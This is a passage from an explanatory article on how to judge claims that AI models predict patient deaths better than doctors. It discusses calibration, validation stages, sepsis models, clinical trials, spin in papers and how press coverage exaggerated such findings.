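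Many studies fall short of this standard. Lei, Ruan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 84 studies in *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* and found that 46 had assessed calibration and only 26 had calculated net benefit across thresholds. Twelve of the 46 relied on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives a p-value for the mismatch between predicted and observed risks. The guidance calls this test outdated. It can miss a serious error in a small study or flag a trivial one as significant in a very large study, and the p-value doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models that predict sepsis and its complications after abdominal surgery, only 9 of 45 studies reported an explicit calibration analysis.

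These gaps limit what reviews can conclude. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Logistic Regression for Postoperative Mortality Prediction* (Escandón-Villalobos, Elguezabal-Rodelo and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that tested AI models and logistic regression on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.058 higher for AI models for death within 30 days and 0.051 higher for death within 90 days, though none of the 11 studies had a low risk of bias. The pooled results cover only how well the methods rank patients by risk, so a surgeon can't use them to judge which method gives more reliable risk estimates.

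### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit depends on a threshold that doctors and patients may not agree on, so researchers can plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or no one throughout that range. In the Dhaka lung cancer study, the model had an advantage only at thresholds from about 20% to 75%, so it would not help a doctor who would act at 10%.

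The formula counts missed deaths and correctly reassured survivors indirectly. The numbers of patients who die and survive are fixed, so each additional true positive means one fewer missed death, and each additional false positive means one fewer correctly reassured survivor.

A more serious limitation is that net benefit assumes a choice between acting and not acting. In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues propose extending it to decisions with many possible levels, such as how often to monitor a patient.

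Another alternative is to give each outcome its own cost. Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, did this for a model that predicts death within a year in people with heart failure, to help decide who should get home care. Their costs for quality of life, where negative numbers are good, add up as follows:

| | Dies within a year | Survives |
|---|---|---|
| Home care | −1 | −0.5 |
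| Standard care | 1 | 0 |

With these costs, home care is better for both groups, so a hospital should offer it to everyone and doesn't need a prediction. The researchers meant the numbers as an illustration, but detailed costs can easily have unintended consequences like this one. A single threshold is cruder than a detailed set of costs, but it is easier to check.

The hardest objection to net benefit is that it counts every correctly flagged death as a gain, even if nothing could have saved the patient. A flag's value depends on what doctors do next and whether that helps, which past records may not show. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can be well calibrated after a hospital adopts it and still harm patients, because doctors who withhold treatment based on its predictions can make them come true, just as they can with their own. To detect that harm,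 researchers have to compare patients' outcomes when doctors use the model with outcomes when they don't.

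## Testing the model on new patients and in trials

A model can go through several tests, the last of which compares patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. The earlier tests are cheaper and narrower in scope, so a reader needs to know which one a news report is referring to when it calls a model "validated".

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
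|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Hold back some patients from the same records | The model learned more than the quirks of its training patients | Whether it works in later years or elsewhere |
| Later patients | Use newer records from the same hospital | It copes with changes in patients, treatment and record-keeping | Whether it works elsewhere |
| External validation | Use records from other hospitals | It doesn't depend on one hospital's habits | Whether it works on live data |
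| Silent running | Run it on current patients and hide the predictions from staff | It works with the data that exist at the time | Whether doctors would act on it |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which doctors or patients get the predictions | Using the model changes care or outcomes | Whether the same would happen elsewhere |

The first three tests normally use finished records, so leakage can inflate all their results. Silent running removes most of this leakage because the model can use only the data staff have entered by the time it runs.

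### A model that held up at Duke

In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Nathan Brajer and colleagues applied the first four tests to one model. The model estimates the risk that an adult admitted to a Duke University hospital in North Carolina will die during the stay. It uses basic facts about the patient, plus the blood tests, vital signs and drugs that staff recorded before a doctor ordered the admission.

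| Test | Hospitalisations | Died | AUROC (95% interval) | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, 2014–15 | About 10,800 | 3.0% | 0.87 (0.83–0.89) | 12% |
| Later patients, 2018 | 16,122 | 2.7% | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 9.8% |
| Second hospital, 2018 | 6,586 | 1.8% | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 8.0% |
| Third hospital, 2018 | 4,086 | 2.1% | 0.84 (0.80–0.89) | 9.1% |
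| Silent running, 2019 | 5,273 | 1.6% | 0.86 (0.83–0.90) | 8.5% |

The model ranked patients about equally well in every test. Its positive predictive value fell, but the drop in the death rate is enough to explain that. At 60% sensitivity, the model would have produced about 8 flags for each death it correctly predicted at the first hospital in 2014–15, and about 12 in 2019.

The study's total of 75,247 hospitalisations overstates the size of the test, because about 32,400 of them were used to train the model. The two outside hospitals were also an easy test, because they belong to the same health system as the first and are only 4 and 30 miles from it. The study is therefore weak evidence about hospitals in other regions.

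Running the model silently exposed practical problems that a test on old records would have missed. Some data had changed names since 2015, and the researchers had to match the old names to the new ones before the model could run. The hospital's reporting database updated only once a night, so each score appeared 5 to 29 hours after admission, and a patient who deteriorated on the first evening would not yet have had one.

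No doctor made a prediction in this study, so it doesn't show that the model predicts better than doctors. In a one-page fact sheet, the researchers warn clinicians not to use the scores to decide who gets intensive care. Their model may underestimate the danger of some conditions, as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model predicts sepsis rather than death, but sepsis is a leading cause of death in hospitals.

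In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on patients at their own hospital. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught 33% of them, while alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

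Epic had published better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but argues that this definition is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

The model's performance varied widely elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on another hospital's results, good or bad.

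Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of regression, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, roughly twice the old version's 7% to 14%.

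Those figures show a real improvement, but they treat a whole hospital visit as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees an alert needs to know whether the patient is in danger now. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis began.

The researchers also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count, when the model's scores are unreliable. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

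By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the first. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version saved lives.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Staff at all four health systems saw the new version's alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis required both, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small.

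The same process is much more dangerous when a prediction of death leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit.

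To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 30 of them die within six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 50 die in that time with radiotherapy but 75 without it. The model learned from years when everyone had radiotherapy, so it predicts a 30% risk of death for the first group and 50% for the second. The hospital flags the second group.

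| Policy | Deaths, slow-growing | Deaths, fast-growing | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only patients with slow-growing tumours | 30 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 75% | 0.73 |

The new policy causes 25 extra deaths, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.73. Anyone monitoring only how well the model ranks patients would conclude that it had improved.

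Checking calibration reveals a problem at first, because the model predicted 50 deaths among the flagged patients and 75 die. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model. It would then give those patients a risk of 75%, which matches their death rate exactly, but using it would still keep them from getting a treatment that would help.

Conversely, if the hospital had never treated fast-growing tumours and started treating them because of the model's predictions, 25 fewer patients would die, but the AUROC would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

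Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then any change in treatment made no difference to the outcome. Stable calibration is therefore a poor sign in a model meant to improve treatment decisions. The proof covers a simplified case with two groups of patients and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one.

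Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. These might include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of those patients would get ECMO.

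To detect such harms, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors have access to the model.

### Why a better prediction may not save anyone

A model may not help patients even if it does them no harm. Some patients will die whatever their doctors do, and others are so obviously ill that their doctors learn nothing from an alert. Even a surprising alert can't help if the doctor ignores it or has no further treatment to offer.

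Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients would die, and a model flags 12 of them. Doctors were already worried about 8 of the 12. They act on alerts for 2 of the other 4, and treatment saves one in four such patients. On average, the model prevents half a death per 1,000 patients, so the death rate falls from 2% to 1.95%. A trial would need about 1.2 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

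A Danish trial shows that the problem also arises outside machine learning. *Use of the prognostic biomarker suPAR in the emergency department* covers 16,801 acutely ill patients. Hospitals routinely measured suPAR, a substance in the blood that helps to predict death, during some periods but not others. The test gave doctors better information about risk but had no effect on mortality.

Researchers can make staff more likely to act on a prediction by tying it to a decision. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that the COACH trial gave emergency doctors in ten Ontario hospitals a risk tool for heart failure and provided standardised follow-up care for patients who needed it. In Sweden, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) gave risk scores to ambulance dispatchers who had to choose which patient went first because there were more patients than ambulances (*Machine learning assisted differentiation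 of low acuity patients at dispatch*). A trial of a package like COACH's can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the extra care.

### Prompts for conversations in cancer care

Some trials use mortality predictions for purposes other than preventing deaths. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used predictions to prompt clinicians to ask cancer patients about their goals and wishes for treatment. The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine University of Pennsylvania clinics. All the clinics started with usual care and switched to the new system in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge design.

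A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email comparing the number of conversations they had held with the number their colleagues had held. They also received a link to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week who had the highest estimated risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, clinicians got a text message unless they had opted out.

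Clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation for 15.2% of high-risk patients' appointments under the new system, compared with 3.6% under usual care. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported similar figures after 40 weeks, 13.5% and 3.4%.

Among patients in the trial who died, 7.5% of those under the new system had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 10.4% of those under usual care. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many died in hospital, went into intensive care or entered a hospice. The trial did not test whether patients lived longer.

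The finding about cancer drugs is less secure than the one about conversations. The raw numbers give an odds ratio of 0.70, but the published ratio is 0.25, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment for clinic and time period. From week 17, no clinic was giving usual care, so later patients had no comparison group from the same period.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the emails and text messages that came with them. Conversations became more common even with patients the model had not flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments. A list based on age and cancer stage might have worked almost as well, but the researchers did not test one.

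A later trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, focused on the prompts and included 4,450 patients at high risk of dying within 180 days. Prompting both clinicians and patients produced only a marginal improvement in recorded conversations over an active control.

### Alerts from heart tracings

The best evidence that a mortality prediction can save lives comes from *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. Doctors treating patients in the intervention group received an AI report on the heart tracing, with a warning if the model predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates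 of death over time, was 0.83.

Among patients with high-risk tracings, those in the intervention group also received more intensive care, and the reduction in deaths was mainly among these high-risk patients (hazard ratio 0.69). We would expect this pattern if the alerts worked. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, includes no other randomised trial that reports a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

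But one trial is not enough to settle the question. The 95% interval for the main hazard ratio ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true effect could be tiny. Among patients with high-risk tracings, deaths from heart causes were 0.2% with alerts and 2.4% without, a difference so large that it probably overstates the benefit. The researchers don't know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths, and *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of them declared financial interests in the system. The trial may also have underestimated the benefit, because it randomized patients rather than doctors, and doctors may have applied what they learned from the alerts to control patients.

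Another trial of alerts from heart tracings, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, found no benefit. Its model detected weakly pumping hearts instead of predicting death. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for 17.1% of the intervention group and 17.3% of the control group. Within 30 days, 4.3% of the intervention group and 4.5% of the control group died, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). The alerts didn't lead to more ultrasounds, so a reduction in deaths was unlikely.

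### The Dutch trial that changed one treatment plan

The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht comes closest to testing whether machine learning predicts death better than doctors do, because its researchers measured doctors' judgement and also gave some of the doctors a model's predictions. The model, RISKINDEX, uses a patient's age, sex and laboratory results from the first two hours in the emergency department to estimate the risk of death within 31 days, according to *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*.

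ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports results for 1,303 patients. The model had an AUROC of 0.84, lower than the 0.88 to 0.98 in earlier tests at three other hospitals. Doctors' answers to three questions, about their concern, the severity of the illness and whether a death would surprise them, had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76. If the questions allowed only a few answers, part of the gap between the model and the doctors comes from that format. But the model also ranked patients better than three standard scores, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75.

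Doctors saw the prediction after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. They changed the plan for 1 of the 644 patients in the intervention group. Hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups.

The model's prediction was higher than the doctors had expected for 26.6% of patients, so it gave them some new information. They may have distrusted the prediction, or had nothing more to offer those patients. An earlier prediction, before doctors had settled on a plan, might have had more influence.

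With only 45 deaths in each group, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. A rough 95% interval for the difference in death rates runs from 2.6 percentage points lower with the model to 2.9 points higher. But if doctors changed only one treatment plan, the model is very unlikely to have prevented more than one death.

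## Checking how the paper reports its claim

Spin can be accidental, and it seldom involves a false number. Researchers may report every result correctly in their tables and still claim more in the title, abstract or conclusion than the results support. Most people who hear about a study never see the tables, so it is worth checking the wording against the methods before accepting the claim.

### From the abstract back to the methods

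A good place to start is the strongest sentence in the abstract or conclusion. It often contains a verb such as "outperformed" but leaves out what the model was compared with, which outcome it predicted and how performance was measured. The methods and results should supply those details.

| Wording | What to look for | The wording goes too far if |
|---|---|---|
| "Outperformed clinicians" | How many clinicians made predictions, and what they could see | No clinician predicted anything |
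| "Significantly better" | A test of the difference for each outcome | The difference was significant for only some outcomes |
| "Validated" | Where the test patients came from | They came from the same records as the training patients |
| "Accurate" | Calibration, and positive predictive value at a stated threshold | The only evidence is an AUROC |
| "Can guide treatment" | A trial, or at least a calculation of net benefit | The researchers measured only how well the model ranks patients |

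Collins and colleagues, who wrote the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, use the term "evaluation" instead of "validation" because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A model that performs well at one hospital may not perform well at the next, as users of the Epic sepsis model found.

Their guideline has a separate list of 13 items for abstracts, including the horizon, the number of patients who had the outcome, and confidence intervals for the performance figures. The number of outcomes can change how readers judge a claim. For example, the Maastricht researchers' claim that their sepsis models outperformed doctors was based on 13 deaths.

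If a paper first appeared as a preprint, comparing the two abstracts can show whether the researchers later narrowed their claim, as the Johns Hopkins team did in its study of surgical patients.

### Common forms of spin

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) documented many examples in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*. They reviewed 62 cancer studies, published between January and early September 2019, whose authors said they used machine learning to build prediction models.

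Papers often claim superiority without testing it. In 32 of the 62 studies, the researchers compared their model with someone else's published model, and in 19 they claimed theirs was better. Only one team ran the published model on its own patients. The others compared their results with figures from the original paper, which came from different patients. That can be very misleading, because a score such as GRACE works much better in some groups of patients than in others.

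Researchers also recommend models for clinical use before anyone has tested them on data from elsewhere. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, examined 152 machine learning studies from 2018 and 2019 across all areas of medicine. In 21 abstracts, researchers recommended their model for daily practice, but 20 of those models had no external validation. In 11 of the cancer studies, researchers named clinical use as the next step. None of the 11 teams had assessed whether using the model would improve decisions, and only three had checked calibration.

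*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a review of medical imaging studies, describes an extreme case. One team had tested its model only on past eye scans, but its abstract gave a web address where patients could upload their own scans and use the model.

Another form of spin is to build several models and report only the best. One team in the cancer review planned five machine learning models and reported two. The abstract of its paper described a model "superior to conventional statistical methods". Another team planned four models and reported only the "most robust".

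Choosing the best result inflates it even if all the models are equally good. If the errors in their scores are independent, then on average

best score ≈ true AUROC + c × standard error

where c depends on the number of models. It is about 1.16 for five models and 2.03 for 29, the largest number that any abstract in the cancer review mentioned. With a true AUROC of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.02, the best of five will score about 0.82 and the best of 29 about 0.84. In practice the inflation is smaller, because models tested on the same patients tend to have good or bad luck together. It disappears if the researchers choose the winner first and then test it on new patients.

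A weak comparator can also get a flattering name. Dhiman and colleagues warn against comparing flexible models with "vanilla" logistic regression, which has a single weight for each variable and so can't treat both very low and very high temperatures as dangerous. A statistician can deal with this by adding a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

A neural network can learn a curved relationship between a predictor and mortality without an analyst specifying it. If the network beats a regression that has no squared term for that predictor, the result may show only that the regression was not set up to fit the curve. Calling that regression "conventional statistics" hides the missing term from readers.

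The phrase "standard of care" can also mislead. Doctors use the Revised Cardiac Risk Index, but surgeons add their own judgement to it. A researcher who calls the index the standard of care for predicting death implies that the model beat current practice as a whole, when it beat only the index.

Dhiman and colleagues found that 35 of the 62 cancer papers contained strong words, such as "superior" or "accurate", that the evidence didn't support. One melanoma paper had "Accurately Predict" in its title, although the age groups in its abstract differed from those in the main text. Three papers had graphs with compressed axes.

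These counts depend on the reviewers' judgement, because there was no established method for detecting spin in prediction studies. The review's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives 27% as the share of studies whose methods and results didn't match, but the main text gives 15 of 62, which is 24%.

Spin also occurs outside AI research. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to classify 663 abstracts of psychiatric trials and meta-analyses, and 296 of them (45%) had possible or probable spin.

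### Claims about clinicians in imaging studies

The review by Nagendran and colleagues is the most relevant to headlines about doctors, because every study in it had a clinician baseline. They searched for papers from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, with at least one expert at reading medical images. They found 81 studies that were not randomised trials. The abstracts made these claims:

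| Claim in the abstract | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI was superior to clinicians | 23 |
| AI was comparable or better | 13 |
| AI was comparable | 25 |
| AI helped clinicians do better | 14 |
| AI was not superior | 2 |
| No specific comparison | 4 |

None of the 23 abstracts that claimed superiority mentioned a need for prospective studies, which collect new data according to a plan made in advance. Abstracts are short, which partly excuses the omission. But researchers called for such studies in only 31 of the 81 papers' discussion sections, which had more space.

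The designs seldom justified that confidence. Only nine studies were prospective, and only six of those tested the model in real clinical work. The median study had four experts. In 45 studies the human group also included non-experts, which can lower the group's average score and make the model look better by comparison, although 41 of those papers reported the experts' results separately. In 33 studies, the clinicians saw no patient information other than the image.

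The test sets were also unlike ordinary practice, because a median of 44% of cases had the disease or other outcome. Where the outcome is rarer, a model's positive predictive value will be much lower than in these test sets.

The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies (72%) at high risk of bias. The published figures may therefore be wrong, but this doesn't prove that the models were worse than the clinicians. Two randomised trials had reported results by then, one favouring doctors and the other favouring AI assistance. In the first, with 350 children at eye clinics in China, an AI system diagnosed cataracts with 87% accuracy, while senior consultants achieved 99%. The same system had scored 98% in an earlier study without randomisation. In the second, doctors who had AI assistance during colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 29% of patients, compared with 20%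 for doctors without it.

Nagendran and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of AI, such as models that predict death from health records. The evidence on mortality models is somewhat less bleak. In their review of heart failure models, Aerts and colleagues rated 25% of studies at high risk of bias and found the risk unclear in another 37.5%.

### Guidelines that work as checklists

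Researchers have written several guidelines for studies of medical AI. Most are for authors, but readers can use them too.

| Guideline | Type of study | Use for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | Finding out what the paper leaves out |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Building or testing a prediction model | Judging whether the methods could have distorted the results |
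| DECIDE-AI | Early use of an AI decision aid with patients | Checking what the paper reports about safety and how staff used the system |
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials of AI | Checking how the paper reports the trial |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Large language models in health care | Finding out what the paper leaves out |

The TRIPOD+AI checklist has 27 main items, divided into 52 parts. These bear most directly on claims that a model beats something else:

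- Item 3a covers existing models for the same purpose. If a paper doesn't mention any, the researchers may have avoided a strong competitor.
- Items 9b and 6c cover when staff measured each predictor and what treatments patients received, which helps a reader to look for leakage and treatment effects.
- Item 10 covers the reasons for the sample size. A study large enough to estimate one model's AUROC may be too small to show that it differs from another's.
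- Item 12e covers the measures used to evaluate models and, where relevant, to compare them.
- Item 15 covers how the researchers chose any thresholds.
- Items 18c and 18d cover the protocol and registration, which let a reader see whether the researchers planned the comparison before they had the results.
- Item 23a covers confidence intervals, including those for important groups of patients.

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) developed PROBAST+AI to replace an earlier tool. Of its 34 questions, 16 are about the quality of a model's development and 18 are about the risk of bias in its evaluation, meaning a systematic error that makes the model look better or worse than it is. One question is whether every predictor would be available when a doctor needs the prediction. Others cover leakage between training and test data, and whether the researchers assessed calibration and net benefit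 as well as discrimination. The tool has a separate rating for applicability, because a sound study of intensive care patients may be irrelevant to a family doctor.

Neither checklist covers comparisons with clinicians. Researchers could follow TRIPOD+AI completely without reporting how many doctors made predictions, how senior they were or what information they could see. A study could also get a low risk-of-bias rating from PROBAST+AI even if the doctors had much less information than the model, because the tool assesses the estimate of the model's performance, not the fairness of the comparison. Readers therefore also have to check whether the doctors and the model made predictions for the same patients, at the same moment, with the same information and in the same form.

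### Complete reporting and sound design

A paper can be complete and still describe a bad study. Suppose researchers state clearly that they tested their model on the same patients they had used to train it. They have reported the test properly, but the result is nearly worthless. PROBAST+AI has a question about this fault, while TRIPOD+AI requires only that the researchers describe what they did. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI, their checklist, is not a tool for judging quality. A careful team can also leave out so much that nobody can tell whether its study was done well.

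Citing a guideline doesn't prevent spin either. Only five of the 62 cancer papers cited one, and Dhiman and colleagues give all five as examples of likely spin. One team that cited the original TRIPOD guideline concluded that its neural network "outperforms logistic regression", although it had compared only how well the two ranked patients. The guidelines may still have helped. Of the 32 teams that compared their own models with each other in the discussion, only four considered calibration as well as discrimination, and two of those had cited TRIPOD. These numbers are too small to show that the guideline made the difference.

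### Whether practice has improved

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether researchers follow the guidelines. It assessed 53 studies of models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare, most often whether they will die or become severely ill. Papers on machine learning models met an average of 28.4% of the items in TRIPOD+AI, while papers on conventional models met 38.1% of those in the original TRIPOD (95% confidence interval for the difference, 4.1 to 15.4 percentage points). No study fully reported how the researchers chose the sample size.

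The two groups were judged by different checklists, so the gap doesn't prove that machine learning researchers report their work less well. The review also can't show whether TRIPOD+AI has changed anything, because 50 of the 53 studies date from 2020 or 2021 and the guideline came out in 2024. Sixteen teams said they had followed TRIPOD, but only seven supplied a completed checklist. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) argues that the acceptance of such standards depends on journals adopting them. Journals could press harder for completed checklists, since only four of the 53 COVID-19 papers appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD to authors.

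Percentages from different reviews are hard to compare. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of 28 studies of cancer patients, gives an average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60%, about twice the COVID-19 figure. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since Partheniadis and colleagues counted an item only if the paper contained every part of it.

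Counting how many studies report a given measure avoids some of this difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review, covers 75 studies of intensive care patients with sepsis. The table compares it with the cancer review and with Lei and colleagues' review of sepsis models.

| Studies reviewed | Assessed calibration | Assessed usefulness for decisions |
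|---|---|---|
| 62 cancer studies from 2019 | 18% | 8% |
| 84 studies of death from sepsis, reviewed in 2026 | 55% | 31% |
| 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, reviewed in 2026 | 51% | 49% |

In *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023) found an even lower figure for earlier work, with no calibration measures for 494 of 522 models. Researchers therefore seem to report calibration and usefulness more often than they used to, though sepsis researchers may always have done so more than cancer researchers. Prospective evaluation, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive, is still rare. Only three of the 75 intensive care studies included it.

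Newer studies may compare models with more clinicians than older ones did. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer models, covers 56 studies, 40 of which compared models with clinicians to judge whether they were useful. The average was 12 clinicians per model, while the median in the older imaging studies was five. But a few very large studies can raise an average well above the median, and one study in the review had 109 clinicians. The review also included only externally validated models, so it probably left out many of the weakest studies.

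Abstracts show less sign of improvement, at least in research on joint replacement. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a September 2026 review, describes a study by Singh and colleagues that checked abstracts from two 18-month periods against four TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four. Fewer than one in five gave performance figures with confidence intervals. That share did not rise between the periods, and the share that gave the number of participants fell.

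To find out whether spin has become less common, reviewers would have to apply the same method to papers from before and after the new guidelines. They now have SPIN-PM, a framework for detecting spin in prediction studies. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, a review protocol from October 2026, includes a plan to use it on models that predict infections in intensive care.

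## Following the claim through press release and headline

Most people who hear that AI predicts death better than doctors read it in a news story, and many see only the headline. Between the paper and the headline, a university or journal usually writes a press release summarizing the study for journalists. According to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, releases have become the main link between academia and the media, and journalists under pressure to write more in less time often use them without enough checking. To find where a claim changed, a reader can note at each step what the model is said to have predicted and outperformed.

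### How a Cox model became a doctor

The title of the 2018 study of coronary artery disease by Steele and colleagues claims only that machine learning "can outperform conventional survival models". The Francis Crick Institute in London, where Steele worked, put "AI beats doctors" in the headline of its press release, but explained in the text that the AI had beaten a model designed by experts.

Health Exec's *AI models predicts mortality risk from CAD better than physicians* also has a headline that doesn't match its text. Its first sentence correctly says the comparison was with expert-designed models. The article later says the algorithm found variables "previously not included in physician predictions", although the study didn't include any predictions by physicians.

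ITPro's *An AI is better at diagnosing heart disease than a doctor* also changed the model's task. The model predicted mortality in patients who already had a diagnosis of coronary artery disease. The article gives the AI an "80% prediction rate" and the expert model 70%, a gap of ten percentage points. The C-indexes were 0.801 and 0.793, a difference of 8 pairs of patients in 1,000. The 70% may be a slip for 79%.

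| Where the words appeared | What the AI beat |
|---|---|
| Abstract by Steele and colleagues | "a traditional Cox model comprising 27 expert-selected variables" |
| Press release, text | A model designed by experts |
| Press release, headline | "doctors" |
| Health Exec, first sentence | "models designed by medical experts" |
| Health Exec, headline | "physicians" |
| ITPro, headline | "a doctor" |

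The word "expert" probably contributed to the error. Experts had chosen the 27 variables, so it was fair to call the comparator an expert-designed model. Shortening that to "experts" suggests that doctors made the predictions, since experts in medicine are usually doctors, but choosing variables for a formula is not the same as forecasting a patient's death.

### The score that doctors "get right"

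In 2025, Johns Hopkins University issued a press release about the study that used heart tracings to predict complications after surgery. The headline included the words "better than doctors", but the text compared the model with risk scores.

ScienceBlog's *AI Reads Hearts Better Than Doctors to Predict Surgery Deaths* blends the two versions. It calls the model a dramatic improvement over current risk tools, "which doctors get right only about 60% of the time". This makes the tools' errors sound like doctors' mistakes. A patient with a low score on the Revised Cardiac Risk Index can still have a heart attack, even if the doctor calculated the score correctly.

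The 60% is also hard to trace, because it doesn't match the index's AUROC (0.668), sensitivity (52%) or accuracy (72%) for the composite outcome.

Some of the strong wording came from the researchers. ScienceBlog quotes the lead author, Carl Harris, expressing surprise that ten seconds of data can "predict really well if someone will die after surgery". But the tracing alone did not predict death in hospital significantly better than the index did, and the strongest results came from the model that also used medical records.

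### NYUTron and the six physicians

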